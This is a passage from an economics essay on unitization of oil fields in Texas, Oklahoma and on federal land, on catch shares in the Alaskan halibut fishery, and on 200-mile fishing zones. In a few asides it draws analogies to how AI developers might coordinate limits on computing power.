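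These disputes faded as a field aged, because further drilling and production brought the estimates closer together and left less oil to argue over. Private units therefore tended to form late, when the owners had already paid for the surplus wells and used up much of the pressure. Owners agreed most easily before anyone knew where the oil was or after nearly everyone did. They found it hardest to agree in the years between, when a unit would have saved the most.

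Company files cannot show for certain that imperfect information was the cause, because fields differ in many other ways. Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio tested the idea in a laboratory bargaining experiment modelled on unitization (*Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*). They found that imperfect information affected how bargainers divided the gains and undermined their agreements. The results were highly consistent with earlier bargaining experiments by Alvin Roth and his colleagues that had nothing to do with oil, which makes it less likely that the trouble was specific to Texas oilmen. However, a laboratory game cannot reproduce nine years of negotiation over a real field.

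### The cost of a partial agreement

When some owners refused to join, the others could form a unit without them. The owners of the Slaughter field in west Texas tried and failed to unitize all 71,000 acres. They ended up with 28 subunits or operating areas, ranging from 80 to 4,380 acres.

Each of these areas now had neighbours, just as the original leases had. To stop oil from moving across the boundaries, the operators drilled some 427 water-injection wells along them. Libecap and Wiggins put the total cost at $156 million, or about $360,000 a well. The wells weren't needed to produce the oil and only protected each group of owners from the next, much as offset wells had done in the drilling race.

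Slaughter was an extreme case of a common problem. Of 21 Texas fields that the *Oil and Gas Journal* featured between 1950 and 1970, at least 16 had subunits. Libecap and Wiggins also examined company records on seven Texas fields and found that none had a complete unit.

### Three sets of rules

Bargaining was much more successful on federal land, where firms lease drilling rights from the government under the Mineral Leasing Act of 1920. Congress added rules on units in 1930, after competing producers on the North Dome of the Kettleman Hills field in California had begun to reduce the government's royalties. The rules rewarded firms that joined a unit by letting their leases last as long as the unit did, while ordinary leases ran for up to 20 years. Unitized land also did not count toward the limit of 246,080 acres that one firm could lease in any state.

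A federal unit typically began with a promising rock formation that nobody had developed. The leaseholders usually combined their land within six months, under a majority rule, and divided the cost of exploration by acreage. When the operator found oil, the Bureau of Land Management marked off the proven area, and only the leases inside it shared the revenue, again by acreage. The bureau could enlarge or shrink the area as new wells revealed more. A firm that thought the operator was neglecting its lease could drill there itself. If it found enough oil, it could demand that its lease be added to the proven area, and it could recover a multiple of its drilling costs.

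The firms could accept such a simple formula because none of them yet knew whose land was good. The formula also protected any firm whose lease turned out to be rich, because dry leases in the unit received nothing.

Older federal fields had the same acreage exemption, but firms had drilled them before trying to form a unit. Libecap and Wiggins found that negotiations there dragged on and often failed, as they did in Texas and Oklahoma. Salt Creek, the largest field in Wyoming, was discovered in 1917 and had no unit until 1939. The timing of the bargain therefore seems to have mattered more than how generous the government's terms were. By the same reasoning, AI developers would find it easier to agree before they know which of them is ahead, although evidence about oil leases cannot establish that.

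Oklahoma instead passed a law in 1945 that allowed its Corporation Commission to force every leaseholder on a reservoir into a unit once 85 percent had agreed. In 1951 the legislature lowered the threshold to 63 percent, weighted by acreage. The law applied only to proven land in developed fields, so owners already knew a good deal about their leases when they began to bargain. In a random sample of 261 fields for which the commission's files recorded the level of support, 134 had support between 67 and 99 percent. Under a unanimity rule, a single refusal could have blocked a complete unit on any of those 134 fields.

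Texas required every owner to agree to a unit. Its antitrust laws had effectively prohibited units until 1949, when the legislature allowed voluntary ones for maintaining pressure or recovering oil by injection. As in Oklahoma, owners had to develop a field before they could unitize it. If some owners refused to join, the Railroad Commission commonly approved subunits that left them out.

Libecap and Wiggins found that the share of oil from units covering a whole field differed sharply between states. They used Wyoming to represent federal policy because most of its land is federal.

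| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When units usually formed** | During exploration | After development | After development |
| **Consent required** | Majority | 63 percent from 1951 | Everyone |
| **Share of output in 1948** | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| **Share of output in 1960** | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| **Share of output in 1975** | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Part of the gap could come from geology or age, since owners agree more readily on small fields and on nearly exhausted ones. After adjusting for the average size of each state's fields and how much of its oil was already gone, Libecap and Wiggins still estimated that in 1975 federal policy put Wyoming's share 59 percentage points above Texas's, and that Oklahoma's law put its share 14 points above Texas's. With only three states, this method cannot separate the effect of the law from anything else peculiar to each state. The Wyoming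 estimate is more convincing than Oklahoma's because evidence from the older federal fields independently supports it.

### Why the same firms blocked the laws

Firms that gained from staying out of units had a reason to oppose any law that would force them in, even if such a law might have reduced the money wasted in private bargaining. Libecap and Wiggins argue that this opposition is why the states with the worst bargaining problems did not get the strongest laws.

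Small firms stood to lose two advantages if a field was run as one unit. Some held good leases that a majority would probably undervalue. Many also benefited from per-well quotas and spacing exemptions that let them drain their neighbours' oil. A one-acre lot in Kilgore, in the East Texas field, had 27 producing wells. A unit that paid by acreage would have given its owners almost nothing.

Small oil firms had little influence over federal policy. Federal leases were large, up to 2,560 acres for prospecting, so fewer small firms held them. Federal land also supplied only 3 percent of American oil in 1936, and lobbying Congress cost a small producer more than lobbying a state legislature. Libecap and Wiggins found no recorded opposition to the federal rules. As the landowner, the government also collected royalties, so it had a direct interest in fields being run well. Texas and Oklahoma taxed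 oil production, but private landowners received most of the royalties there.

In Oklahoma, earlier reforms had reduced what small firms stood to lose from unitization. The state set minimum distances between wells in 1935 and introduced compulsory pooling in 1941. Pooling combines small tracts until they are large enough for one well, whereas unitization combines the tracts over all or much of a reservoir. Once new fields were drilled fairly uniformly, the owner of a small tract had fewer chances to drain oil from neighbouring tracts.

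Even so, bills for compulsory unitization failed in 1941 and 1943. The 1945 law passed with concessions, including the 85 percent threshold and an exemption for fields more than 20 years old. Opponents forced repeal votes in both houses in 1947, then challenged the law before the state's Supreme Court. By 1951, with West Cement Medrano producing far more oil than before, the legislature could lower the threshold with little controversy.

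Texas had more small producers than Oklahoma, and they were better organized. In 1930 the average Texas producer, excluding the ten largest companies in each state, was 63 percent the size of the average Oklahoma one. Within three years of its discovery, the East Texas field alone had three times as many firms as all of Oklahoma had reported in 1930. By 1948 Texas had some 3,400 small independent producers. Their association, the Texas Independent Producers and Royalty Owners Association, helped defeat a 1947 bill that would only have permitted *voluntary* units. The 1949 law passed after its sponsors strengthened the unanimity rule and added protection for owners who did not sign. Repeated attempts to pass compulsory unitization over the next 26 years all failed. Even compulsory pooling did not pass until 1965, after the courts had struck down some of the quotas that favoured small tracts.

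### Did Texas need units less?

MacDonald accepts that politics mattered but suggests that the size of landholdings also helps explain the difference between the two states. Settlers in much of Oklahoma received 160-acre plots during the land run, when the government opened territory to whoever claimed it first. Texas often transferred land in far larger blocks. In 1997 the average farm still covered slightly more than 600 acres in Texas and just under 200 in Oklahoma. A single company could lease an entire Texas ranch, which perhaps covered a whole oil field, so Texas may have had less need for a law to bring separate owners together.

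To test this, MacDonald drew a random sample of about 300 fields from each state, using 1999 lists. One operator controlled every lease in 65 percent of the Texas fields but only 18 percent of the Oklahoma fields. The average field had about three operators in Texas and six in Oklahoma. Owners had unitized about 4 percent of the Texas sample and 25 percent of the Oklahoma sample.

A field with one operator does not need a unit agreement, so a fairer comparison includes only fields with more than one. Owners had unitized about 11 percent of these fields in Texas and 31 percent in Oklahoma, assuming that every unitized field had more than one operator. Land tenure explains some of the difference between the states, but a large gap remains. That gap could reflect age, because the Oklahoma fields in the sample averaged 50 years old and the Texas fields 31.

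Age matters much less among the largest fields, which averaged 62 years old in Texas and 65 in Oklahoma. Eight percent of these fields in Texas had a single operator, and none in Oklahoma did. Where control was divided, owners had unitized about half of the large fields in Texas and 91 percent of those in Oklahoma. Owners on 85 percent of the large Texas fields were using injection or other methods to maintain pressure or recover more oil. But without a unit, they often had to drill more injection wells and put them in worse places, as at Slaughter.

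The figures also describe ownership half a century after the main political fights, when companies could already have bought out many of their neighbours. Land tenure does not explain why small producers in Texas fought so long and hard against bills that the state supposedly did not need. The two explanations fit together fairly well if the typical Texas field was small and had one operator, while thousands of opponents came from a few enormous fields, above all East Texas. Politics still explains the law itself better than land tenure does.

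Later research supports MacDonald's premise that divided ownership obstructs production. Leonard and Parker (2017) compared horizontal drilling between 2005 and 2015 on more than 40,000 parcels of land on and around the Fort Berthold Indian Reservation, above the Bakken shale. Federal policy had divided the land into a mixture of private, tribal and fragmented ownership before anyone discovered oil there. Leonard and Parker found that subdivision and fragmented ownership delayed drilling and made it less likely. The result was too little drilling, because developing the shale efficiently meant dealing with many owners. Divided ownership had led to too much drilling on older fields, where each owner could take the common oil alone.

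### Can compulsion leave an owner worse off?

The case for forcing holdouts into a unit assumes that some division of the revenue would leave everyone better off. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) shows that this can be false when a field contains both oil and gas, because every possible unit plan may leave at least one owner worse off than some arrangement without a unit.

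For example, suppose Gray owns the gas in a field and Olsen owns the oil. Both value the oil at 60 and believe that a unit would save them 10 in costs. But they disagree about future gas prices, so Gray values the gas at 60 and Olsen at 30.

Gray thinks the whole unit is worth 130 and can expect 60 on his own, so he needs at least 46 percent of the unit. Olsen thinks the unit is worth 100 and can also expect 60 on her own, so she needs at least 60 percent. Together they need 106 percent, so no fixed division satisfies both, even though both believe that a unit would save money. If they each owned half the oil instead and disagreed about its price, whoever expected a higher price would value both the whole field and their own half more highly. Each would then accept slightly less than half, and they could agree.

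Owners can sometimes get around this by giving up the single share. In *The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States* (2001), Smith and Libecap discuss agreements that divide a field into several participating areas or divide its production into phases. Gray could then take his income mainly from gas and Olsen hers mainly from oil. But their interests in how to run the field would differ again, because producing the gas early reduces the pressure that pushes the oil up.

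A regulator who imposes a single formula on such a field therefore harms someone, at least by that owner's own estimate. The proof establishes that this can happen, but not how often it does. It is less of a concern where owners hold similar mixtures of oil and gas, because price changes affect them all alike.

No contract can cover everything that may happen over the life of a field, and Mohan and Goorha (2011) argue in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* that a unit can suffer from the opposite of the race to drill. Several parties can each obstruct the use of a resource, leaving it underused, a problem they call an anticommons. A unit is therefore not always better than competition, and some of the firms that refused to join may have had sound reasons.

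### Compulsory unitization laws

Most American oil states eventually allowed unwilling owners to be forced into a unit if the plan had enough support. The Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission's *IOGCC Model Statute and Fieldwide Unitization References* (1999) lists how much support a plan needed in each of 30 states, as of June 2000.

| Minimum support for a compulsory unit | States |
|---|---|
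| None | Alaska, Indiana, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Virginia |
| 51 to 65 percent | Arizona, Illinois (water injection only), New York, Ohio, Oklahoma |
| 66⅔ to 75 percent | Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, Mississippi, New Mexico, North Dakota, South Dakota, Utah, West Virginia |
| 80 percent | Colorado, Montana, Wyoming |
| Two different thresholds | California, Kentucky, Nebraska |
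| No compulsory law | Maryland, Texas |

Besides a vote, the commission's model law requires the state agency to find that the unit is necessary to prevent waste and protect the owners' rights, and that the extra oil and gas will be worth at least what it costs to produce. The law also requires consent from a set percentage of royalty owners, who receive part of the revenue without paying to operate the wells. The commission warned against setting this percentage too high, because royalty owners are often numerous and hard to find.

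Forcing owners to unitize also does not settle how to divide the shares. When owners cannot agree on a formula, the agency has to choose a "just and reasonable" one, and owners who object can challenge it in court. In *Gilmore v. Oil and Gas Conservation Commission* (1982), the Wyoming Supreme Court considered a formula with eleven factors, including several measures of past production and of the rock's capacity to hold oil. According to Rogers, the plan had barely won the 75 percent support it needed. The court upheld it, reasoning that delay would waste oil and that preventing waste took priority over giving each owner exactly his fair share. An Alabama court accepted a much simpler formula, based 60 percent on the rock's pore volume and 40 percent on productivity. Neither formula is obviously correct, which helps explain why private owners could argue about theirs for years.

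Some states have also moved closer to the federal practice of forming units early. Older laws allowed compulsory units only for injection projects on declining fields. Alabama amended its law to clarify that owners may unitize during a field's first stage of production. Operators have used early units for offshore exploration, gas from coal seams and horizontal drilling.

In 2015, Texas still had no law that could force the last unwilling owner into a unit covering the whole field. The Permian Basin Petroleum Association and other trade groups there had drafted a compulsory unitization bill in the late 1990s, but no legislator introduced it. Kramer's *Unitization* (2015) names Texas and Pennsylvania as the only major producing states without a compulsory procedure. The compact commission's earlier list does show one in Pennsylvania, which requires no vote, but none in Texas. Texas did have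 its 1965 pooling law, though Kramer notes that operators rarely used it until shortly before he wrote.

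## Did catch quotas end the race to fish?

Catch quotas generally slowed the race to fish once regulators divided them among individual fishers. A quota on the total catch alone could speed up the race, because fishers used more boats and faster gear to compete for a larger share. Texas oil producers had similarly competed under state limits by drilling extra wells.

Catch shares removed much of the reason to hurry by fixing each fisher's share of the catch in advance. They also raised the price of some species. It is less certain that they rebuild fish stocks. The people who received the first shares gained far more than those who came later.

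### How a limit on the total catch speeds up fishing

Regulators who want to protect a fish stock often set a total allowable catch, the most that all boats together may land in a season. They close the fishery once the boats reach it.

Suppose the limit is 10,000 tonnes and 50 boats each land 10 tonnes a day. They reach the limit in 20 days, when each has landed 200 tonnes. If fish sell for $2,000 a tonne and a boat costs $150,000 a year, each owner makes a profit of $250,000.

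One owner then spends another $50,000 a year on gear that doubles his daily catch. The season shortens only slightly, to 19.6 days, but he lands 392 tonnes and takes in about $384,000 more. The other owners each lose about 4 tonnes to him, so they buy the same gear. The season then shrinks to 10 days, and each owner lands 200 tonnes again but makes $50,000 a year less. Fishing is still profitable, so newcomers keep arriving until the fishery has 100 boats.

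| | Boats | Daily catch per boat | Season | Yearly catch per boat | Yearly profit per boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At first** | 50 | 10 tonnes | 20 days | 200 tonnes | $250,000 |
| **After everyone buys faster gear** | 50 | 20 tonnes | 10 days | 200 tonnes | $200,000 |
| **After newcomers arrive** | 100 | 20 tonnes | 5 days | 100 tonnes | $0 |

The fleet lands 10,000 tonnes in every case, so the limit protects the fish. But the fishery's yearly profit falls from $12.5 million to nothing. If the stock grew and regulators doubled the limit to 20,000 tonnes, the increase would help only until the fleet grew to 200 boats and the season again lasted five days.

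*A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use* (Homans and Wilen, 1997) describes this process in general form. Regulators choose a harvest they consider safe for the stock, then set the season's length according to how much the fleet can catch. Boats enter until nobody earns a profit at that season length, which increases the fleet's capacity and leads regulators to shorten the season again. The model therefore determines the harvest, fleet size, season length and stock together. Such a fishery can keep its fish but still lose its profits, whereas Gordon's unregulated fishery (1954) could lose both. Homans and Wilen estimated the model with data from the North Pacific halibut fishery, where the season had almost disappeared.

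### The two-day halibut season

Halibut are large flatfish that crews catch on long lines of baited hooks. The season off Alaska lasted about 125 days in 1975 (Kotlarov 2018, *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*). By 1980 it was down to about 25 days, and by the late 1980s thousands of boats were racing one another in two- or three-day openings known as derbies.

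Joining the fishery was easy because halibut fishing took little special skill and almost any vessel would do, from an open skiff to a converted crab boat. Canadian boats had left American waters by then, but their departure only made room for more American ones, according to IPHC (1993), a report by the International Pacific Halibut Commission. By 1990 the commission had issued more than 6,900 licences, and 4,270 vessels landed halibut.

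Crews fished during the opening whatever the weather, and they abandoned gear that kept killing fish. Nearly all the halibut reached the market at once, so most of it had to be frozen. The fleet also caught fish too fast for regulators to stop it in time, and in some areas exceeded the catch limit by as much as 7.6 percent.

The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which allocates the catch off Alaska, began in 1983 by proposing a three-year moratorium on new entrants. The White House's Office of Management and Budget objected that this would not end the race, because the boats already there would keep competing, and the Secretary of Commerce rejected the plan. In the example above, a moratorium would stop the fishery at 50 boats and a 10-day season. That is better than 100 boats and five days, but every owner would still have bought the faster gear.

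Canada acted sooner, giving each of British Columbia's 435 halibut vessels its own quota in 1991, after the season had shrunk from 61 days in 1982 to 10 in 1990. In 1994, according to IPHC's *Annual Report 1994* (1995), boats could land their fish at any time between March 1 and November 15. The commission's director, Donald McCaughran, wrote that Canadian fishers were earning at least a dollar more per pound. He was an outspoken supporter of quotas, but Kotlarov cites research that found an even larger premium. Kotlarov considers those prices the main reason many Alaskan fishers changed their minds.

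The council approved individual quotas for Alaska in December 1991 by seven votes to four, and they took effect in 1995. The Federal Register (1995) lists a halibut season from March 15 to November 15 for all areas except the waters off Washington, Oregon and California. Kotlarov gives the average season since then as 145 days, but the official seasons, which NOAA Fisheries lists up to 2012, run for roughly eight months each year. The figure may be a misprint for 245.

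The excepted area is a useful comparison because boats there fished for the same species without individual shares of the year's catch. In 1994 its non-tribal commercial fishery opened for three periods of ten hours each. The boats landed 72 percent of the fishery's yearly limit in the first period and had exceeded it by the end of the third. Regulators had capped what each boat could land in one opening, but the cap did not slow the fishery. The commercial season still lasted ten hours until the Pacific Fishery Management Council approved a three-day season for 2020, according to SeafoodNews' *PFMC OKs a 3-day Halibut Season*.

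### How a catch share works

The most common kind of catch share is the individual transferable quota. The holder owns a percentage of the total allowable catch, usually for the long term, and can sell it. Resources' *Can Catch Shares Save Fisheries?* contrasts these quotas with air pollution permits, which cover fixed amounts. Fish stocks rise and fall naturally, and percentages let regulators change the total every year without renegotiating anyone's share.

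In Alaska, quota comes in units. Each person's allowance for the year is

allowance = (units held ÷ all units in the area) × total allowable catch.

In 2017 southeast Alaska had about 60 million halibut quota units and a commercial limit of 4.212 million pounds. A person with 599,799 units, or 1 percent, could therefore land about 42,120 pounds. A bigger engine would have got that person to the fishing grounds sooner, but would not have allowed a larger catch. Oil quotas based on acreage had the same advantage over quotas per well, because drilling more wells did not raise them.

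The council gave quota to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990. Each person's share depended on their best five years of landings from 1984 to 1990. Hired skippers and crew received no quota for their work on other people's boats. The government sent applications to 8,000 people, and about 5,000 of them received halibut quota.

The prospect of quotas based on past catch made the race to fish worse for a while. Kotlarov reports that fishers expected years in advance that they would get quota for free, so newcomers joined the fishery and older fishers put off retirement. Some owners kept fishing at a loss to build up a catch record. More people joined before the final rule appeared in late 1993, hoping that the government would move the qualifying years. AI developers would have a similar reason to expand quickly if they expected a future limit to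 be based on their past use of computing power.

A fisher who wants to catch more has to buy quota, so one boat no longer increases its catch at its neighbours' expense. The council heavily restricted quota trading because it wanted to keep a fleet of small, independent boats. New buyers needed at least 150 days' experience as crew. Most owners had to be aboard when their quota was fished, and nobody could hold more than 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the quota units, depending on the area. Other rules tied much of the quota to boats of a certain length.

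**Monitoring.** Crews must give at least three hours' notice before landing, so that officials can meet the boat. They must unload and weigh all their quota fish, which only a registered buyer may receive. The buyer reports the weight electronically, and the government deducts it from the quota holder's account. False reports are still possible, but the crew and the buyer would have to collude.

Crews cannot weigh a catch exactly at sea, so small overruns are common. If a crew exceeds its remaining quota by up to 10 percent, the government deducts the excess from the next year's allowance. Larger overruns can bring civil penalties. New Zealand, one of the countries that use catch shares most widely, instead charges fishers the full value of whatever they land above their quota, so they gain nothing by overfishing on purpose. The charge is hard to set because too low a charge would encourage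 overfishing and too high a charge would encourage crews to dump the extra fish at sea.

American law does not treat a catch share as full ownership. The government can revoke or change it at any time without compensation, and the holder does not own a fish until he catches it. The rule of capture therefore still applies to each fish, but the quota limits in advance how many each holder may catch.

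### Did fishing slow down?

The Alaskan figures changed sharply after 1995, as Kotlarov's data show.

| Alaskan halibut | Before individual quotas | After individual quotas |
|---|---|---|
| **Season** | As little as 2 days in the main areas | About 8 months |
| **Catch compared with the limit** | Up to 7.6 percent over in some areas | 6 percent under on average |
| **Halibut killed by lost gear, per year** | 1.82 million pounds | 180,000 pounds |
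| **Main product** | Frozen | Fresh |

For years, supporters of catch shares had relied on evidence from individual fisheries, which could be special cases. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested the effect of catch shares in 39 American fisheries. They paired each with a similar fishery that did not adopt catch shares at the same time, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in both.

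The paired fishery shows what might have happened without catch shares. Suppose a fishery takes three months to land 80 percent of its catch before the reform and five months afterwards, while its pair goes from three months to four. The method then attributes one month of the two-month increase to catch shares. Birkenbach, in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*, reports a similar effect, with fishers taking about one extra month on average to land 80 percent of the catch.

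An average of one month is much smaller than the change in Alaska. Birkenbach and colleagues explain that earlier rules had already lengthened the season in some of the fisheries, so there was less of a race to stop. In a few fisheries the season became shorter after the reform, mostly for cheaper species that crews caught alongside more valuable ones. A crew with quota for both may catch the cheap fish quickly and then take its time over the valuable fish, whose price depends more on when and how it reaches the market. Fishing can therefore slow down overall while the season for one species gets shorter.

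The matching method could overstate the effect of catch shares if boats that leave a fishery with catch shares move to a paired fishery without them and speed up the race there. The result is still strong evidence, because it covers many fisheries and does not depend on the famous halibut case.

Slower fishing also led crews to take fewer risks. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, studied sablefish, a deep-water species, off the American West Coast. According to KQED, that fishery had a nine-day season in 1994 and a seven-month season after it changed to catch shares in 2001. Pfeiffer matched fishing records with weather data, and the two researchers found that the average yearly rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent. A seven-month season lets crews wait out a storm, which they can hardly do when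 they have only nine days to earn their income.

This measures risk-taking, not deaths. Kotlarov cites two evaluations of the Alaskan halibut and sablefish fleets that found statistically significant falls in deaths and lost vessels during the first six years of quotas. But fishing there remained dangerous, and 15 people died between 2001 and 2015.

### Who gained from the higher prices?

Catch shares can raise profits because boats spend less on racing and fishers can sell their catch when buyers will pay more. The halibut fishery benefited in both ways. Once crews could land halibut through most of the year, nearly all of it went to market fresh, and research that Kotlarov cites found a significant rise in the prices paid to Alaskan fishers.

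Some of that gain came at other people's expense. While Alaska still held derbies, British Columbia's fishers had little competition in selling fresh halibut for most of the year. When Alaska lengthened its season, Canadian prices fell. Within Alaska, value moved from fish processors to fishers. The rise in fishers' income therefore overstates the gain to the whole industry.

Fisheries for other species had less to gain from a longer season. Most Alaskan sablefish still goes to Japan frozen, so the timing of the catch matters less, although sablefish prices rose too. The researchers who compared 39 fisheries later extended their method to prices in 54. They found that prices rose for commercially important species that can be sold fresh, but results were mixed for cheaper and less prominent species.

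The first quota holders received most of the lasting benefit. A permanent right to part of a profitable catch is worth roughly all the profit it is expected to bring, and in Alaska the government gave the first holders that right for free. Later buyers must pay for those future profits in advance. In 2017 Linda Behnken, head of the Alaska Longline Fishermen's Association, told Mongabay that halibut quota in southeastern and south-central Alaska cost about $60 per pound. At that price, the 1 percent share in southeast Alaska was worth about $2.5 million.

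The dockside price of halibut was $4.86 a pound in 2010, according to *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*. At that price, a buyer paying $60 a pound for quota would need more than 12 years of sales to cover that cost, before paying for fuel, bait or crew. Halibut prices may have changed by 2017, but the comparison gives an idea of how hard it had become for a young fisher without savings to start.

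McCaughran replied that the largest holders had earned their quota through years of hard work in a dangerous fishery, and he compared buying quota to a farmer buying land. The comparison is reasonable for later buyers, who can sell their quota when they leave. It is less convincing for the original gift, since the crews had faced the same dangers and received nothing. An auction would have given the public some of the windfall, but federal law at the time prohibited auctions of fishing quota. Since 2000 the government has charged holders a fee of up to 3 percent of the value of their catch, which pays for running the programme and does not recover the windfall.

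### Fewer boats, fewer jobs

Catch shares are supposed to reduce the number of boats, because the race to fish had drawn in more than the fishery needed. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that 4,829 people held Alaskan halibut quota at the start and 2,772 held it by 2010. The number of halibut vessels fell from 2,057 to 1,090. In New England, the fleet catching cod and other bottom-dwelling fish fell from 601 vessels to 450 after catch shares began, according to a government report cited by Mongabay. About 20 percent of fishing operations took roughly 85 percent of the earnings.

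Crew members who keep their jobs after a fishery adopts catch quotas may do reasonably well. *The distributional outcomes of rights-based management in fisheries* compares payments before and after a change to individual transferable quotas. Average daily pay for captains and crew fell slightly, though it remained higher than pay in other industries. Their income also became steadier from season to season, and the gap between workers' and vessel owners' pay narrowed. The rising cost of leasing quota fell mainly on vessel owners. These findings go against the common complaint that quota holders profit at their crews' expense. But average daily pay leaves out people who no longer have a job on a boat. They bore much of the harm, and unlike owners who left, they had no quota to sell.

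Small ports lost business as well. During a derby, boats saved time by landing their catch close to the fishing grounds, which favoured remote villages. With eight months to fish, they could sail to a larger port with several competing buyers and better transport. Some villages ended up with fewer boats, fewer landings and fewer residents who owned quota. In 2004 the council began to let 42 coastal communities, and later others, buy quota and lease it to their residents, though they had to pay for quota that their neighbours had received free.

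The council's limits on trading prevented more extreme consolidation, but they also kept the fishery from becoming as cheap to run as it could have been, and owners found ways around them. Owners were supposed to be aboard, but those who had received quota at the start could hire a skipper if they owned part of the boat. The council expected this practice to fade away. In 2016 hired skippers still landed more than 37 percent of the halibut caught under the quotas it covered. Kotlarov also reports evidence of secret leasing, in which some owners bought a temporary stake in a boat to appear to qualify. As the council tightened the rules, transfers for medical emergencies more than doubled between 2015 and 2017.

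Critics also feared that quotas would lead crews to throw away good fish. If a crew may land only a fixed weight, it can earn more by dumping small or damaged fish and keeping the best, a practice called high-grading. Alaska's rules therefore require crews to keep every halibut of legal size as long as someone aboard has unused quota for it. Quotas also ended one kind of waste by letting sablefish crews with halibut quota keep halibut they would previously have had to throw back. It is hard to say how much high-grading took place, because the government did not begin placing observers on the halibut fleet until 2016 and so had little independent evidence of what crews did at sea for two decades.

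Boats that leave one fishery can also add to the race in another. Alaska's halibut derbies had attracted salmon boats and converted crab boats, so boats could clearly move between species. The number of halibut vessels fell by nearly 1,000, but not all of those boats necessarily stopped fishing. A government that introduces catch shares in one fishery and leaves nearby fisheries open may only move some of the excess boats elsewhere.

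### Did the fish recover?

A fisher with a permanent share has more reason to care about the future of the stock. Suppose cutting this year's total by 1,000 tonnes would let the fleet catch an extra 1,500 tonnes over the next few years. The holder of a 1 percent share gives up 10 tonnes and later gets 15, so he should support the cut. In a derby, he couldn't be sure of getting any of the later fish.

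The incentive is much weaker when a fisher acts alone. A fisher with a 1 percent share who secretly lands an extra tonne keeps all of it and bears very little of the damage, like a small firm on a Texas oil field. Catch shares can therefore make fishers more willing to accept a low limit, but someone still has to set that limit and enforce it.

The best-known evidence on fish stocks comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008), which assembled records of 11,135 fisheries around the world from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had individual transferable quotas or something similar. The paper counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its highest earlier catch. By that measure, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the rate among those with quotas was about half the rate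 among the others.

That difference could be misleading if governments tended to introduce quotas where the fish were already doing well. To address this, Costello and colleagues compared quota fisheries only with fisheries in the same ecosystem or for related species, and also tracked individual fisheries before and after the change. In the matched comparisons, collapse was about 7 percentage points less common in the quota fisheries. How governments chose the fisheries could still explain a fixed gap like this, so the change over time is more important. Each additional year under quotas reduced the rate of collapse by about half a percentage point, which roughly cancelled the yearly increase elsewhere. They calculated that only 9 percent of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all of them had switched to quotas in 1970.

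These checks do not fully answer the objection, because matching by species and ecosystem cannot account for a government that improves its science and policing when it introduces quotas. Governments had introduced quotas mainly in a few places, including Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. All of these have capable governments, so a poorer country could not count on the same result.

The comparison is also uneven, because every fishery with individual quotas has a limit on the total catch, while many of the others had none. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the limit itself, which a government could impose without dividing it into shares. Collapse was also measured by catches, an imperfect measure because catches can fall when regulators cut the limit to protect the fish or when buyers lose interest. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that a measure based on the stock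 would be better, but no global database of stocks existed at the time. They concluded that well-designed catch shares "may prevent" collapse and warned against endorsing them everywhere. The university's press release, *New Study by UCSB, Hawaii Scientists Offers Solution to Global Fisheries Collapse* (Foulsham, 2008), was less cautious and presented catch shares as able to reverse collapse.

Alaskan halibut shows that slower fishing does not necessarily mean a recovering stock. The stock was already declining when quotas began, and IPHC's *1995 Annual Report* records the smallest harvest in 11 years. Landings recovered to nearly 75 million pounds in 2002, but by 2014 they had fallen to less than 24 million. In 2018 Kotlarov described the total weight of the stock as near its historic low, even though the fleet had stayed below its limit on average since 1995.

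Much of the decline came from slower growth. The average 20-year-old female halibut was 66 inches long in 1985 and 48 inches in 2014. Scientists have not established why, but they suspect competition from other species and changes in the food supply, neither of which catch shares could affect.

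## What did 200-mile fishing zones change?

The 200-mile zones gave coastal governments the power to keep foreign boats out of most of the world's good fishing grounds. Quotas depend on that power, because foreign fleets could otherwise take whatever fish domestic crews leave in the water. Alaska could divide its halibut among its own fishers partly because foreign boats no longer fished there. But the zones did not make governments set safe catch limits, and they did not settle who owns fish that swim between countries' zones.

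### How coastal states claimed the sea

For centuries most coastal states controlled only a narrow strip of sea, commonly three nautical miles wide. Any country's boats could fish on the high seas beyond it. After the Second World War, factory trawlers began to catch and freeze fish for months at a time, thousands of miles from home. A coastal state could restrain its own crews, but it had no power over foreign trawlers fishing outside its strip.

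On September 28, 1945, U.S. President Harry Truman issued two proclamations. In one he claimed the oil and minerals of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to the American coast. In the other he asserted a right to set up fishing conservation zones in the high seas nearby. Where foreign boats already fished, the United States would regulate them only by agreement with their governments. It never set up a zone under the proclamation.

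Other governments took the precedent much further. Chile and Peru have narrow continental shelves, so a claim to the seabed was worth little to them. In 1947 both claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, and Ecuador joined them in a common declaration in 1952. Historians usually trace the distance to Chilean whaling companies, which wanted protection from foreign fleets and found a rough model in a neutrality zone that American republics had declared in 1939. It had little to do with where fish live. The United States rejected these claims, and when Ecuador and Peru seized American tuna boats, it reimbursed the owners for their fines.

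Iceland, which earned most of its export income from fish, forced other European countries to deal with wider fishing limits by extending its own to 12 miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limits with Royal Navy protection, in the disputes known as the Cod Wars. Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' net cables, and ships from both sides rammed each other. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not exclude British boats from the 50-mile zone on its own authority. Iceland had refused to take part in the case and ignored the ruling.

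Britain had the stronger navy, but Iceland hosted an important NATO base, which its government threatened to close. In June 1976 Britain accepted a limit of 24 trawlers at a time in Iceland's 200-mile zone for six months, after which it had no right to fish there. Iceland could act alone because British boats had to enter its waters to catch its fish, whereas AI developers abroad can work without entering the country that wants to restrict them.

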